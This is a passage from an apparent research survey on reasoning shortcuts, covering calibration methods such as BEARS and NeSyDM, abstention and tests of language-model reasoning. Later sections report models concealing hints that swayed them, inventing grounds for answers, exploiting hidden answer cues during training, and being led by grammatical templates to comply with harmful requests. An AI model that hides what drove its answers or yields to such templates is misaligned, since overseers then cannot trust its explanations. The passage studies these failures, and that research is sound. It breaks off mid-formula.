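All three architectures got at least 98% of familiar sums right but only about 43% of the digits, as expected if they always learned one of the two shortcuts. Both shortcuts read only 0 and 1 correctly, and these make up 6 of every 14 digits, or 43%, if each training pair appears equally often in either order. On sums missing from training, DeepProbLog's answer accuracy was 6%. Each shortcut gives the right total for only one of the 18 possible new pairs, counting order (1 + 1), which is also about 6%.

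The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for DeepProbLog alone and with each method that Marconato and colleagues tried. Lower is better.

| Method | Concepts, familiar sums | Concepts, new sums | Answers, familiar sums | Answers, new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
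| Probabilistic concept model | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

BEARS more than halved both calibration errors on new sums. It was also selective, with low uncertainty only about the value 0. This is the right pattern. An image of a 1 has only one possible reading, but one of the shortcuts also reads 3 as 1, so a prediction of "1" is not fully trustworthy.

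The improvement came with worse calibration on familiar sums, where answer ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.09. Averaging the networks made the model less confident in answers that were 99% accurate, because the networks did not fit perfectly. In theory, a mixture of perfectly fitting maps has no uncertainty about familiar answers.

With the Semantic Loss model, BEARS reduced concept ECE on new sums from 0.88 to 0.37, but answer ECE fell only from 0.95 to 0.75. A likely reason is the extra network that computes the answer, which is trained only on the answers 0, 1, 5 and 6. Because BEARS rewards disagreement about digits but not about how to add them, this network can stay confident about sums it never learned, even when the digits are uncertain.

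### Why general-purpose methods did worse

Dropout and the Laplace approximation both start from one trained network. Dropout switches off random neurons at prediction time and averages the results over many repetitions. The Laplace approximation averages predictions over weights drawn from a bell curve centered on the trained weights. Both methods therefore examine small variations of one network. A network that reads 2 as 3 usually differs more than that from one that reads 2 as 4, so these methods tend to miss the alternative reading. With two of the three architectures, the Laplace approximation also added unwarranted uncertainty about 0.

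An ordinary ensemble trains several networks separately, so they can learn different readings of the digits, but two networks with very different weights can still read every digit the same way. The ensemble in this experiment included a term to encourage variety, but the term did not depend on the rule. With DeepProbLog, the ensemble's results varied considerably between runs, as one would expect if finding a second shortcut depended on luck. With Logic Tensor Networks, the ensemble did not improve concept calibration on new sums.

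The probabilistic concept model predicts a bell curve for each concept instead of a single score. The curve can represent uncertainty about a blurred digit, but nothing in the model's training specifically makes it more uncertain about digits with several valid readings.

BEARS takes longer to train. The last of its five DeepProbLog networks took about seven times as long per batch of images as an ordinary model, because its training objective also depends on the other four.

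### Calibration is not the same as avoiding errors

BEARS did not repair the shortcut. With DeepProbLog, concept accuracy stayed at 43% on familiar sums and answer accuracy stayed at 6% on new ones. With the Semantic Loss model, answer accuracy on new sums was only 1%. The only benefit of BEARS is the warning it provides, and the experiments did not test what happens when a model abstains in response.

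The reported ECE is not enough to determine how well abstention would work. Suppose a model gets 6 of 100 new sums right, as BEARS did with DeepProbLog, and abstains when its confidence is below 80%. If it gives every answer a confidence of 45%, its ECE is 0.39, and it abstains on all 100 sums, avoiding 94 errors. If it is instead certain of 38 wrong answers and gives the other 62 a confidence of about 11%, its ECE is again about 0.39, but it gives all 38 wrong answers and abstains on the rest. Evaluating abstention therefore requires the error rate at each level of coverage and the number of correct answers the model would withhold on familiar sums.

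The driving results have the same limitation, because the test used ordinary driving images under the usual rules. The emergency rule from the earlier example therefore remains hypothetical. The dataset, BDD-OIA, contains about 16,000 training images, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog on it, because it was the only one of their architectures that guaranteed obedience to the traffic rules. BEARS lowered average concept ECE from 0.84 to 0.58. The F1 score fell slightly for actions, from 0.72 to 0.70, and rose for concepts, from 0.34 to 0.42.

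Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) later found bugs in the code that measured accuracy and calibration for BEARS and for RSBench, a set of benchmark tasks for reasoning shortcuts. In the recomputed results, published in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, BEARS still reduced concept ECE on driving images, from 0.39 to 0.16, but the original model was much less overconfident than first reported.

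The digit results barely changed. A model that is certain of every digit and gets about 43% of them right should have an ECE of 0.57, not the reported 0.69. Comparisons between methods measured with the same code are therefore more reliable than the absolute values.

### A single model that links its concepts

BEARS needs several networks to express the link between "red light" and "pedestrian". Van Krieken and colleagues built the neurosymbolic diffusion model (NeSyDM), a single model that can learn such links. It starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps, basing each step on the concepts already filled in.

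When the image shows a pedestrian, a shortcut-aware NeSyDM might first give "red light" a probability of 0.5 and draw "yes" or "no" at random. It would then predict "pedestrian" from both the image and that draw, filling in "no pedestrian" after a "yes" and "pedestrian" after a "no". Over many draws, half the results would be "red light only", half "pedestrian only", and none "neither". Within each step, the model still treats the remaining hidden concepts as independent, which keeps the calculation manageable.

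The training data contain no concept labels, so the model generates a set of concepts that fits the known answer, hides some of them and learns to fill them back in. The training objective also rewards correct answers and a wide spread of probability over sets of concepts. One version of the model spreads probability over all sets. A second version, which spreads it only over sets that give the correct answer, did better on most measures.

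The table compares that better version with DeepProbLog and with BEARS applied to DeepProbLog. The figures are averages over ten runs on MNIST-Half.

| Measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy, familiar sums | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Answer accuracy, new sums | 6% | 6% | 28% |
| Concept accuracy, familiar sums | 43% | 43% | 71% |
| Concept accuracy, new sums | 39% | 39% | 62% |
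| Concept ECE, familiar sums | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Concept ECE, new sums | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

NeSyDM was much better calibrated than BEARS here and classified more digits correctly. Its concept accuracy was 71%, so if it classified every 0 and 1 correctly, it was right on about half of the 2s, 3s and 4s. The two shortcuts fit the training sums as well as the correct labels do, so the higher accuracy must come from some tendency of the model or its training, and it may not appear on other tasks.

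It mostly disappeared on MNIST-Even-Odd, a harder dataset with eight training sums and 49 shortcuts, in which every digit is ambiguous. NeSyDM's concept ECE on familiar sums was 0.03, against 0.29 for BEARS, but it identified only 20% of the digits correctly and got almost none of the new sums right. On driving images, BEARS was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.16 against 0.19 for NeSyDM.

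NeSyDM normally gives the most common answer among its draws, even when many of the draws disagree. The share of draws that support that answer would be a natural signal for abstention, but van Krieken and colleagues did not test this. Their results also depended on how strongly training rewarded a wide spread of probability. Too strong a reward slowed learning and too weak a reward could leave the model overconfident, so they tuned this setting to balance accuracy and calibration. Measuring concept calibration requires concept labels, so a user without any would need another way to choose the setting.

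NeSyDM can handle far more linked concepts than the digit tasks involve. On maps divided into 30 × 30 squares, it estimated how hard each of the 900 squares was to cross, and a standard algorithm used these estimates to look for the easiest route. The algorithm found it in 97% of cases, compared with 94% for the best earlier method. The experiment did not measure shortcuts or concept calibration.

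### When the model also learns the rule

BEARS and NeSyDM both start with the correct rule in these experiments. Bortolotti and colleagues tested models that also have to learn the rule. They began with a control task that has no shortcuts, adding two digits without limiting the task to a few sums. Most models learned both the digits and the rule well.

They then changed the task to predicting whether the sum is odd or even. Answer F1 scores stayed at 0.90 or higher, but no model had a concept F1 above 0.49, and the learned rules did about as well as chance or worse. Even DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, had a concept F1 of only 0.43. In a task based on images of simple objects, the three models tested had answer scores of 0.99 and concept scores between 0.19 and 0.25. The two that had to learn the rule scored 0.01 on it.

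One of the models was a version of BEARS with several concept networks and a single learned rule. On the odd-or-even task, this version raised concept F1 from 0.07 to 0.30, but the score for the rule fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Because all the networks share one rule, the ensemble cannot represent uncertainty about it. On the addition task, which had no ambiguity to reveal, answer F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.76, although results varied widely between runs. Rewarding disagreement can therefore harm a model that has no shortcut. The reported results do not show whether the model's confidence became better calibrated.

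Bortolotti and colleagues also tried three common ways to prevent shortcuts without concept labels:

- Reconstruction makes the model rebuild the image from its concepts.
- Entropy maximization encourages the model to use all the available concept values across the dataset.
- Contrastive learning trains the model to give similar concepts to altered versions of the same image and different concepts to different images.

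None of them improved the accuracy of the concepts or the rule on the odd-or-even task, even when combined. Contrastive learning stopped the model from merging different digits, but a model can keep all ten digits apart and still give them the wrong meanings.

Concept labels helped on every measure. Training the final step on the correct rule helped only when the model also had concept labels. In the earlier test on pairs missing from training, teaching only the rule left answer F1 at 0.01. Teaching both the concepts and the rule made the answers accurate, but the learned rule scored only 0.69 on those pairs.

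### Using uncertainty to choose which labels to buy

If labels are the most dependable remedy, concept uncertainty can help decide which ones to pay for. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a puzzle called Kandinsky. Each example has three pictures, each with three coloured shapes. The model must say whether the third picture follows the same pattern as the first two, such as "all the colours are different". One shortcut is to infer shape from colour, for example by calling every red object a square.

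The model started with labels for ten red squares, which were enough for it to answer accurately through a shortcut. In each round, it received the correct labels for the ten objects whose shape and colour it was least certain about. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries, out of about 36,000 objects in the training set. Ordinary DeepProbLog levelled off at around 75%, no better than choosing objects at random. Its uncertainty was a poor guide to which objects to label because it was confident about the concepts it had learned incorrectly.

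This experiment is the most direct evidence that shortcut awareness has practical value, since it measures an improvement in concepts rather than calibration alone. The test was still favourable, because the labels came from the dataset and were always correct, whereas human labellers make mistakes. The model also needed some concept labels at the outset, because it could not learn to answer well without the ten red squares.

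### Guarantees for labels from language models

Having a language model supply the concepts also reduces the cost. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to list features that help people recognize each type of object or animal. The image model Grounding-DINO then searched each training picture for those features and gave every match a confidence score. The method uses the matches that score above a threshold as concept labels.

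Li and Huai choose the threshold with *conformal risk control*, which tunes a setting on a separate calibration set so that the average loss on new data stays below a chosen limit. They apply it to three losses, which measure whether the selected concepts match the image better than those of other classes, whether they represent the class's full list of concepts, and whether they differ from one another. With a limit of 0.2 and 100 calibration images, the average loss on those images must be at most 0.2 − 0.8/100 = 0.192, which leaves a margin for the limited sample size.

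The limits held in tests on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the loss for matching the image was 0.68, below its limit of 0.7, while two earlier methods had losses of 0.88 and 0.99. On a dataset of bird species, the resulting model's accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 74.4% and 63.4% for the earlier methods. Its accuracy on the hardest species was 25%, compared with 20% and 16.7%. Part of the gain came from extra training images, made by pasting examples of rare concepts into other pictures.

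The guarantee does not limit the number of false labels. The formulas for the three losses imply that adding a concept to an image's list can never increase any of the losses, even if the concept is absent from the image. In one example, the method correctly removed "yellow eyes" from a bird's labels because the image model's confidence was below the threshold, but it would have kept a false concept with a high score.

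The guarantee also holds on average over many images, not for each one, and it assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration set. Shortcuts usually fail when the source changes. Li and Huai did not test such a change or let the model abstain, so their results concern the quality of labels more than the detection of shortcuts.

### Answering anyway, withholding the answer or asking a person

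Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, designed a "Sidecar" model that always gives an answer but withholds its explanation when it is unsure about the concepts. Its first network predicts the concepts and, separately, an answer. If the highest concept probability is above 0.75, a second network computes the answer from the concepts, and the user sees those concepts as the explanation. Otherwise, the model ignores the concepts and gives the first network's answer without an explanation.

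Lockhart and colleagues tested this on three simple tasks, such as telling odd digits from even ones, while removing more and more concept labels from the training data. With 75% of the labels missing, the Sidecar model's accuracy was 95.5% to 98.6%, compared with 50.4% to 93.9% for a standard concept model. But at most 0.5% of the Sidecar model's answers came with an explanation. It had in effect become an ordinary image classifier, with almost the same accuracy as a network trained without concepts.

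The switch identified unreliable explanations. On the task of telling living things from vehicles, with half of the labels missing, the model explained 11% of its answers and had a concept F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.51 for the standard model, which explained everything. This is selective prediction applied to explanations, with lower coverage and fewer errors. The score would need to change for driving because it uses only the most likely concept. If a driving model's prediction of a green light were certain, it would pass the check even if its prediction about a pedestrian were completely uncertain.

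Bypassing the concepts makes sense when the user mainly wants an accurate answer on familiar data and does not need an explanation. It is a poor safeguard against shortcuts, because the direct answer may also depend on a shortcut. It also bypasses the rule, so a direct predictor trained on ordinary driving could not apply the emergency rule if it came into force.

Withholding the answer avoids this problem but gives up correct decisions, as in 15 of the 20 emergency scenes in the earlier example. If the model has explicit concepts, a person can instead resolve the uncertain concept without taking over the whole decision. If someone reliably answered "Is there a pedestrian?" in each scene, the rule would give the right action in all 20.

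A system that sorts documents or medical images can often wait for a person's reply, unlike a moving car. The value of asking depends on how much time and effort each question takes and how often the person is right. Asking would also be unnecessary when the model's uncertainty cannot change the answer, as with pedestrians and red lights under the original traffic rule.

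## Evidence that language models take shortcuts

Unlike the models in the previous section, large pretrained models usually have no explicit concept layer, so most of the evidence about their shortcuts is indirect. Some researchers have checked the concepts that pretrained models supply to other systems. Others have changed a cue in the input to see whether the answer changes with it, or audited the models' written reasoning.

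### Whether the theory extends to language models

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models suffer from reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. They are cautiously optimistic because they think pretraining already works like two of the known remedies, concept labels and training on several tasks that share concepts. A caption such as "a man waiting at a red light" is a rough label for two concepts. The web also contains many pictures of pedestrians without red lights and of red lights without pedestrians, so a model that used one concept for both would match many pictures to the wrong captions. Pretraining therefore tests concepts in a vast number of contexts, rather than through a single rule as in the driving example.

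This argument is weaker for specialized concepts because captions seldom mention them. Besides the failures on basic visual concepts noted earlier, Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which pretrained models produced made-up or contradictory statements about a concept.

The theory is also hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no written rule or list of concepts to analyse. Researchers have begun to prove conditions under which a model's internal representations must match human-readable concepts, but they do not yet know what happens to shortcuts when those conditions are not met.

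### Symbol hallucinations

Marconato and colleagues describe the "symbol hallucinations" mentioned earlier as a fault of prompted language models. In the original experiments, however, they occurred in small neuro-symbolic models trained for a single task, and prompted models were the comparison. *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik et al., 2025), the version that the overview cites, also attributes them to the trained models.

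*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of supplying symbols to a program written by a person. In one, a network trained only on inputs and correct answers learned to read the symbols. In the other, a general-purpose model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o, was prompted to list the symbols without any training for the task. The best trained system beat the best prompted system by 11 percentage points at adding handwritten digits, 25 at evaluating handwritten formulas and 31 at identifying plants from their leaves. The best prompted system was ahead by 15 points at answering questions about pictured objects and 39 at working out family relationships from a story.

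Stein and colleagues then checked Scallop's symbols on the questions that Scallop, a trained system, got right and a prompted Gemini model got wrong. The symbols were correct for none of the family questions, 14% of the object questions and 16% of the leaf questions. In one story, Benjamin is Timothy's uncle, Timothy is William's father, and William is Connie's father. The question is how Benjamin is related to Connie. Gemini extracted these facts correctly, but the program could not derive an answer from them and returned "unknown". Scallop's network labeled Benjamin as Timothy's son, which would make him William's brother and therefore Connie's uncle, the benchmark's expected answer.

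These percentages cover only questions on which Gemini failed, so they do not show how often Scallop's symbols are wrong in general. The leaf figure is also less certain than the others because it depends on human judges. Most judgments contradicted Scallop's description of a leaf's edge or shape, but the judges hardly agreed with one another about texture.

The family example does not meet the formal definition of a reasoning shortcut either. The theory assumes that the intended concepts lead to the right answer, but here they do not because the program is incomplete. This weakens the abstention test described earlier, because with a faulty program the meanings that the test compares might not include the intended one, and their agreement would then guarantee nothing.

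The results for prompted models are mildly encouraging. Prompting does not reward a model for distorting a symbol until the program gives the right answer, so the model's mistakes are more likely to be visible. The "unknown" in the family example was in effect an abstention, although nobody designed it as one. But Stein and colleagues warn that fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) could bring the problem back. A language model trained on final answers through a fixed program would have the same ambiguity as the driving model, and its main protection would be pretraining.

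### Concepts supplied by vision-language models

Pretrained models can also label concepts for a smaller concept-based model to learn, as in Li and Huai's method. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tests how good the resulting concepts are, using three image datasets with known concept labels. The first contains computer-generated shapes, and the model must determine whether a red pill-shaped object is present. The second contains celebrity faces labelled by gender, and the third contains images of 200 bird species.

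The table shows answer quality (F1) and concept quality (AUC) for four sources of labels. AUC measures how well a model ranks images that have a concept above images that lack it, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes: answers / concepts | Faces: answers / concepts | Birds: answers / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
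| CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

With CLIP's labels, the answers were about as good as with expert labels on all three datasets, but the concepts were far worse. Their average AUCs were as low as 0.17, which is surprising because a random ranking normally has an AUC of 0.5. The gap from the expert-labelled model is therefore more reliable than the absolute values.

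A model can answer well with poor concepts if its concept scores carry extra information about the answer, a problem called *leakage*. Debole and colleagues measured leakage by predicting the answer from the concepts that should have been least relevant to it. Leakage is present if the model's scores for those concepts predict the answer better than the true values do. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on the shapes was 0.64 for the CLIP-based model in the table and 0.18 for the expert-labelled one. On the birds, it was close to 0 for every model with machine-made labels, so leakage does not explain all the good answers.

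Label quality depended heavily on the images. When Grounding DINO marked a concept as present in a bird photograph, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 18% for the computer-generated shapes. Debole and colleagues suggest that computer-generated pictures differ too much from the images such models were trained on, and think it unlikely that the models have trouble with colours and shapes themselves. Even a pretrained model can thus label a concept reliably in familiar kinds of pictures but fail on new ones.

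The result resembles the joint shortcuts described earlier, but the cause is different, since many of these concepts were already wrong in the training labels. The three labelling models are also small and date from 2021 to 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

### Adding, removing and reversing a cue

Researchers can test for a shortcut by letting a cue agree with the right answer during training, then removing or reversing it. This doesn't require examining the model's concepts. Early evidence came from models trained for a single task. In 2019, for example, Jiang and Bansal found such models answering multi-hop questions by matching keywords. Recent experiments use general-purpose models, often with further training.

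*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) studies models that reason in writing about an image and score its quality. During training, the prompt included a cue that agreed with human ratings, such as a description of the image's source that gave away its quality. At test time, the models' image rankings had a correlation of 0.881 with human rankings when the cue was accurate and −0.027 when it was reversed. With a numerical hint as the cue, the correlation fell from 0.878 to −0.011. Models whose training cues were unrelated to quality changed by less than 0.01, so the mere presence of a cue did no harm. A model that followed only the cue should have had a correlation of about −0.88 after the reversal. The result near zero suggests that the models used both the cue and the image.

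Models can also exploit much less obvious cues. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), each mathematics problem had an index number that was secretly its answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, learned to use these numbers. Its reward rose sharply during training, but it failed when the experimenters removed the number or made it misleading.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) measures how often a model still gives the answer that a cue predicts once the cue stops matching the right answer. A drop in accuracy alone does not prove that the model followed the cue, since the change might have confused it. In one of the paper's six tests, the cue was an earlier value that the model could copy. In another, it was whether the final answer appeared at an odd or even position in the text. Models that wrote out a chain of thought still often followed these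 cues when they no longer matched the right answer. Recursive models, which saw only part of the text at each step and so could not see the cue, were much more stable.

Language models can use grammar as a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied "syntactic templates", which are sequences of parts of speech. They trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. The largest model (13 billion parameters) completed 94% of the facts correctly with their usual template, but 40% with a template from another kind of fact. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) fell from 93% to 42%, so the shortcut affected both models about equally.

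The same experiment included questions that called for abstention. "Where is Paris undefined?" has the grammar of "Where is Paris located?" but no sensible answer, and a model that answers "France" has probably responded to the form of the question and the name. When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites in this way, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. With random words that fitted the template, the rate was between 13% and 24%, so the right sequence of parts of speech was usually not enough to produce the original answer.

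Shaib and colleagues also tested models without planting a cue. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48% when the instruction used a template from another task. Results for Llama-4-Maverick, released in 2025, were mixed. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 84% to 81%. Templates could also get OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

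A model that has already seen a test may answer from memory rather than from a cue. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tries to separate these explanations on MNLI, a test of whether a second sentence follows from a first. Earlier models could often still answer after researchers deleted or shuffled words. If a cue in the second sentence explains this, these changes should reduce accuracy less on items that a model can solve from that sentence alone, and they did. The difference reversed when the experimenters removed function words, the grammatical words such as "not" and "the" that can carry the cue. All eight language models in the experiment showed this pattern on items they had not seen.

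Other experiments show that models reason unstably but don't identify a cue that causes it. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a puzzle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. For example, if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. Changing only the numbers moved the accuracy of GPT-4's June 2023 version from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. Models answered easier questions about the same family without such swings, so trouble with arithmetic or family terms cannot explain the result. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, did better on average but still varied widely. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, class this kind of hidden instability as a robustness failure.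 Such instability is a good reason to distrust an answer, but its cause could be a shortcut, memorization or something else.

A shortcut can be justified. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on sums such as (*a* − *b*) × *c*, keeping only the remainder after division by 38. The models were supposed to write down *a* − *b* before multiplying, but they skipped this step more often when *c* was 0, 2 or 19. If *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever *a* and *b* are, so the model can safely skip the step. If *c* is 19, the answer is 0 when *a* − *b* is even and 19 when it is odd, so a model that skips the step and guesses 0 will often be wrong. A detector that triggered abstention at every skipped step would reject the justified answers as well as the guesses.

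### Contradictory answers and illogical leaps

Researchers can find faults in a model's written reasoning without planting a cue or training the model further. Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", ten times each. Exactly one question in each pair should get a "yes". They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to similar questions.

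The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini (2024), 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) with a short thinking budget. Newer models did not always have lower rates. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84%, compared with 0.45% for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

In one pair of questions, Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" 198 times out of 200, and in the example response they show, it correctly cited the hemispheres. When they swapped the places, it still answered "no" 126 times out of 200. In the example response to that version, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might persuade a reader who saw only that one, but together they show that the model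 did not apply a consistent rule.

Such contradictions have other possible causes. Changing the order of the names might make the model recall different facts, and some questions are ambiguous. Arcuschin and colleagues improved their filter for ambiguous questions over several rounds, which lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. In the typical model with enough cases to analyse, the argument changed but the facts did not in 18% of the unfaithful pairs, so different recall cannot explain those pairs.

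More thinking sometimes made the problem worse by reducing abstention. With a budget of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear answer at least once in ten tries on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. In some cases, the model made up grounds for an answer that it had declined to give when its reasoning was shorter. Explicitly allowing the models to reply "N/A" reduced unfaithfulness slightly for most of them but did not eliminate it.

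Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unjustified leaps, like the one in the Putnam solution described earlier. They gave six models 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess, and examined only solutions with the right final answer. A language model checked the important steps, and a person reviewed every solution it flagged. Thinking models made such leaps less often than ordinary ones, by about 17 percentage points. When a model retried a problem after a confirmed leap, it made another 65% of the time, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Leaps therefore tend to recur on particular problems.

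### Hints that models use but do not mention

A hint test shows more directly that an explanation leaves something out. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

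Young ran the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. Training method and model family predicted disclosure better than model size did. The rates also depend on the definition of disclosure. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so these rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

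Whether a user can detect a shortcut also depends on which text they can see. Many reasoning models produce a long private "thinking" text and then a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model. The thinking text mentioned the hint but the answer did not in 55.4% of cases, and neither mentioned it in 11.8%. The answer therefore left out the hint in 67.2% of cases. These figures rely on keyword matching, and a text can mention a hint without disclosing that the model followed it.

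Models can also fail to report how their own reasoning influenced their answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that inserted text into a model's thinking, such as an instruction to avoid naming Lincoln. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely mentioned them when explaining their choices, and almost never when the inserted reasoning was extreme.

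All these tests plant a known influence, and everyday influences may be different. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead changes parts of ordinary prompts to see which ones alter a model's behaviour, then compares the results with the model's stated reasons. This method found many further cases of unfaithful reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. In other cases, the written reasoning contained no false reason but left out so much that a reader could not have predicted the model's behaviour from it.

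### Why a written explanation is weak evidence

A model's written explanation is also an output, and training may not reward its accuracy. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that current methods of training on verifiable problems reward a correct final answer without requiring the steps to be sound or fully reported. A model can then learn to give a convincing argument for an answer it reached another way.

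Written reasoning is still useful. Most of the reasoning that Arcuschin and colleagues examined showed no such fault, and they recommend using it to reject unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. An obvious leap in a solution gives a system reason to abstain or check further, but a model may have relied on a cue it did not mention even when its explanation looks sound. Similarly, a model's statement that it has checked for a pedestrian does not prove that its answer depended on the check.

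### Cue, concept or explanation

The experiments support different conclusions, and none of them alone establishes that a language model has a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or reverse a known cue | The answer depends on the cue | Whether the model misunderstands a concept or just ignores it |
| Change details that should not matter | The model's performance is unstable | Which cue or memory causes the instability |
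| Compare concepts with correct labels | A concept is wrong | Whether the answer depends on that concept, unless the rule is known |
| Reverse a question and compare the arguments | The stated reasons do not follow a consistent rule | How the model really reached its answers |
| Plant a hint and look for its disclosure | The explanation omits an influence | Whether the model misunderstands any concept |

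A stricter test would combine several of these designs. For example, researchers could train a language model to decide from written traffic reports whether a car may go, using only the correct actions under the original rule. They could then ask the model which concepts applied to each report and introduce the emergency rule. If the model described a pedestrian as a red light, correctly decided that the car should stop under the original rule, but decided that it could go under the new one, that would be strong evidence of a reasoning shortcut. This evidence would still depend on the model's own report of its concepts, and the hint tests show that such reports can leave out what determined the answer.

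## Abstention triggered by outside checks on an answer

Besides reading a model's explanation, a system can check an answer by changing the question or its evidence, running the model again and comparing the results. These checks need only the model's text output, so they work on chatbots whose internals users can't access. The experiments below all use language models without an explicit concept layer.

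### Why repeated sampling can miss a shortcut

The simplest outside check is *self-consistency*. A system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and takes the most common answer or abstains if the answers disagree too much. This works when an unsure model gives varying answers, but it fails when every attempt follows the same cue. A model that matches keywords in the Schmeichel question, for example, will copy the same title each time. Agreement was not evidence of correctness for the driving networks that had all learned the red-light map, and samples from a single network are even more likely to share a shortcut.

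Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course collected from the GPT-4.1 family of models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Some of the questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would inflate both error rates.

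Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it gave the same answer in every order on only 35% of them. Sampling the same question with the options in a fixed order cannot detect this effect of order.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in meaning if not in wording, in each of 15 further samples. They tested *semantic entropy*, which groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors, the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent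 errors.

Other experiments had similar results. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on models trained to follow instructions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which models tend to pick up from their training text and repeat with confidence.

Written reasoning can make errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the thinking mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, so that everything else about each model stayed the same. For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random would match:

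C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

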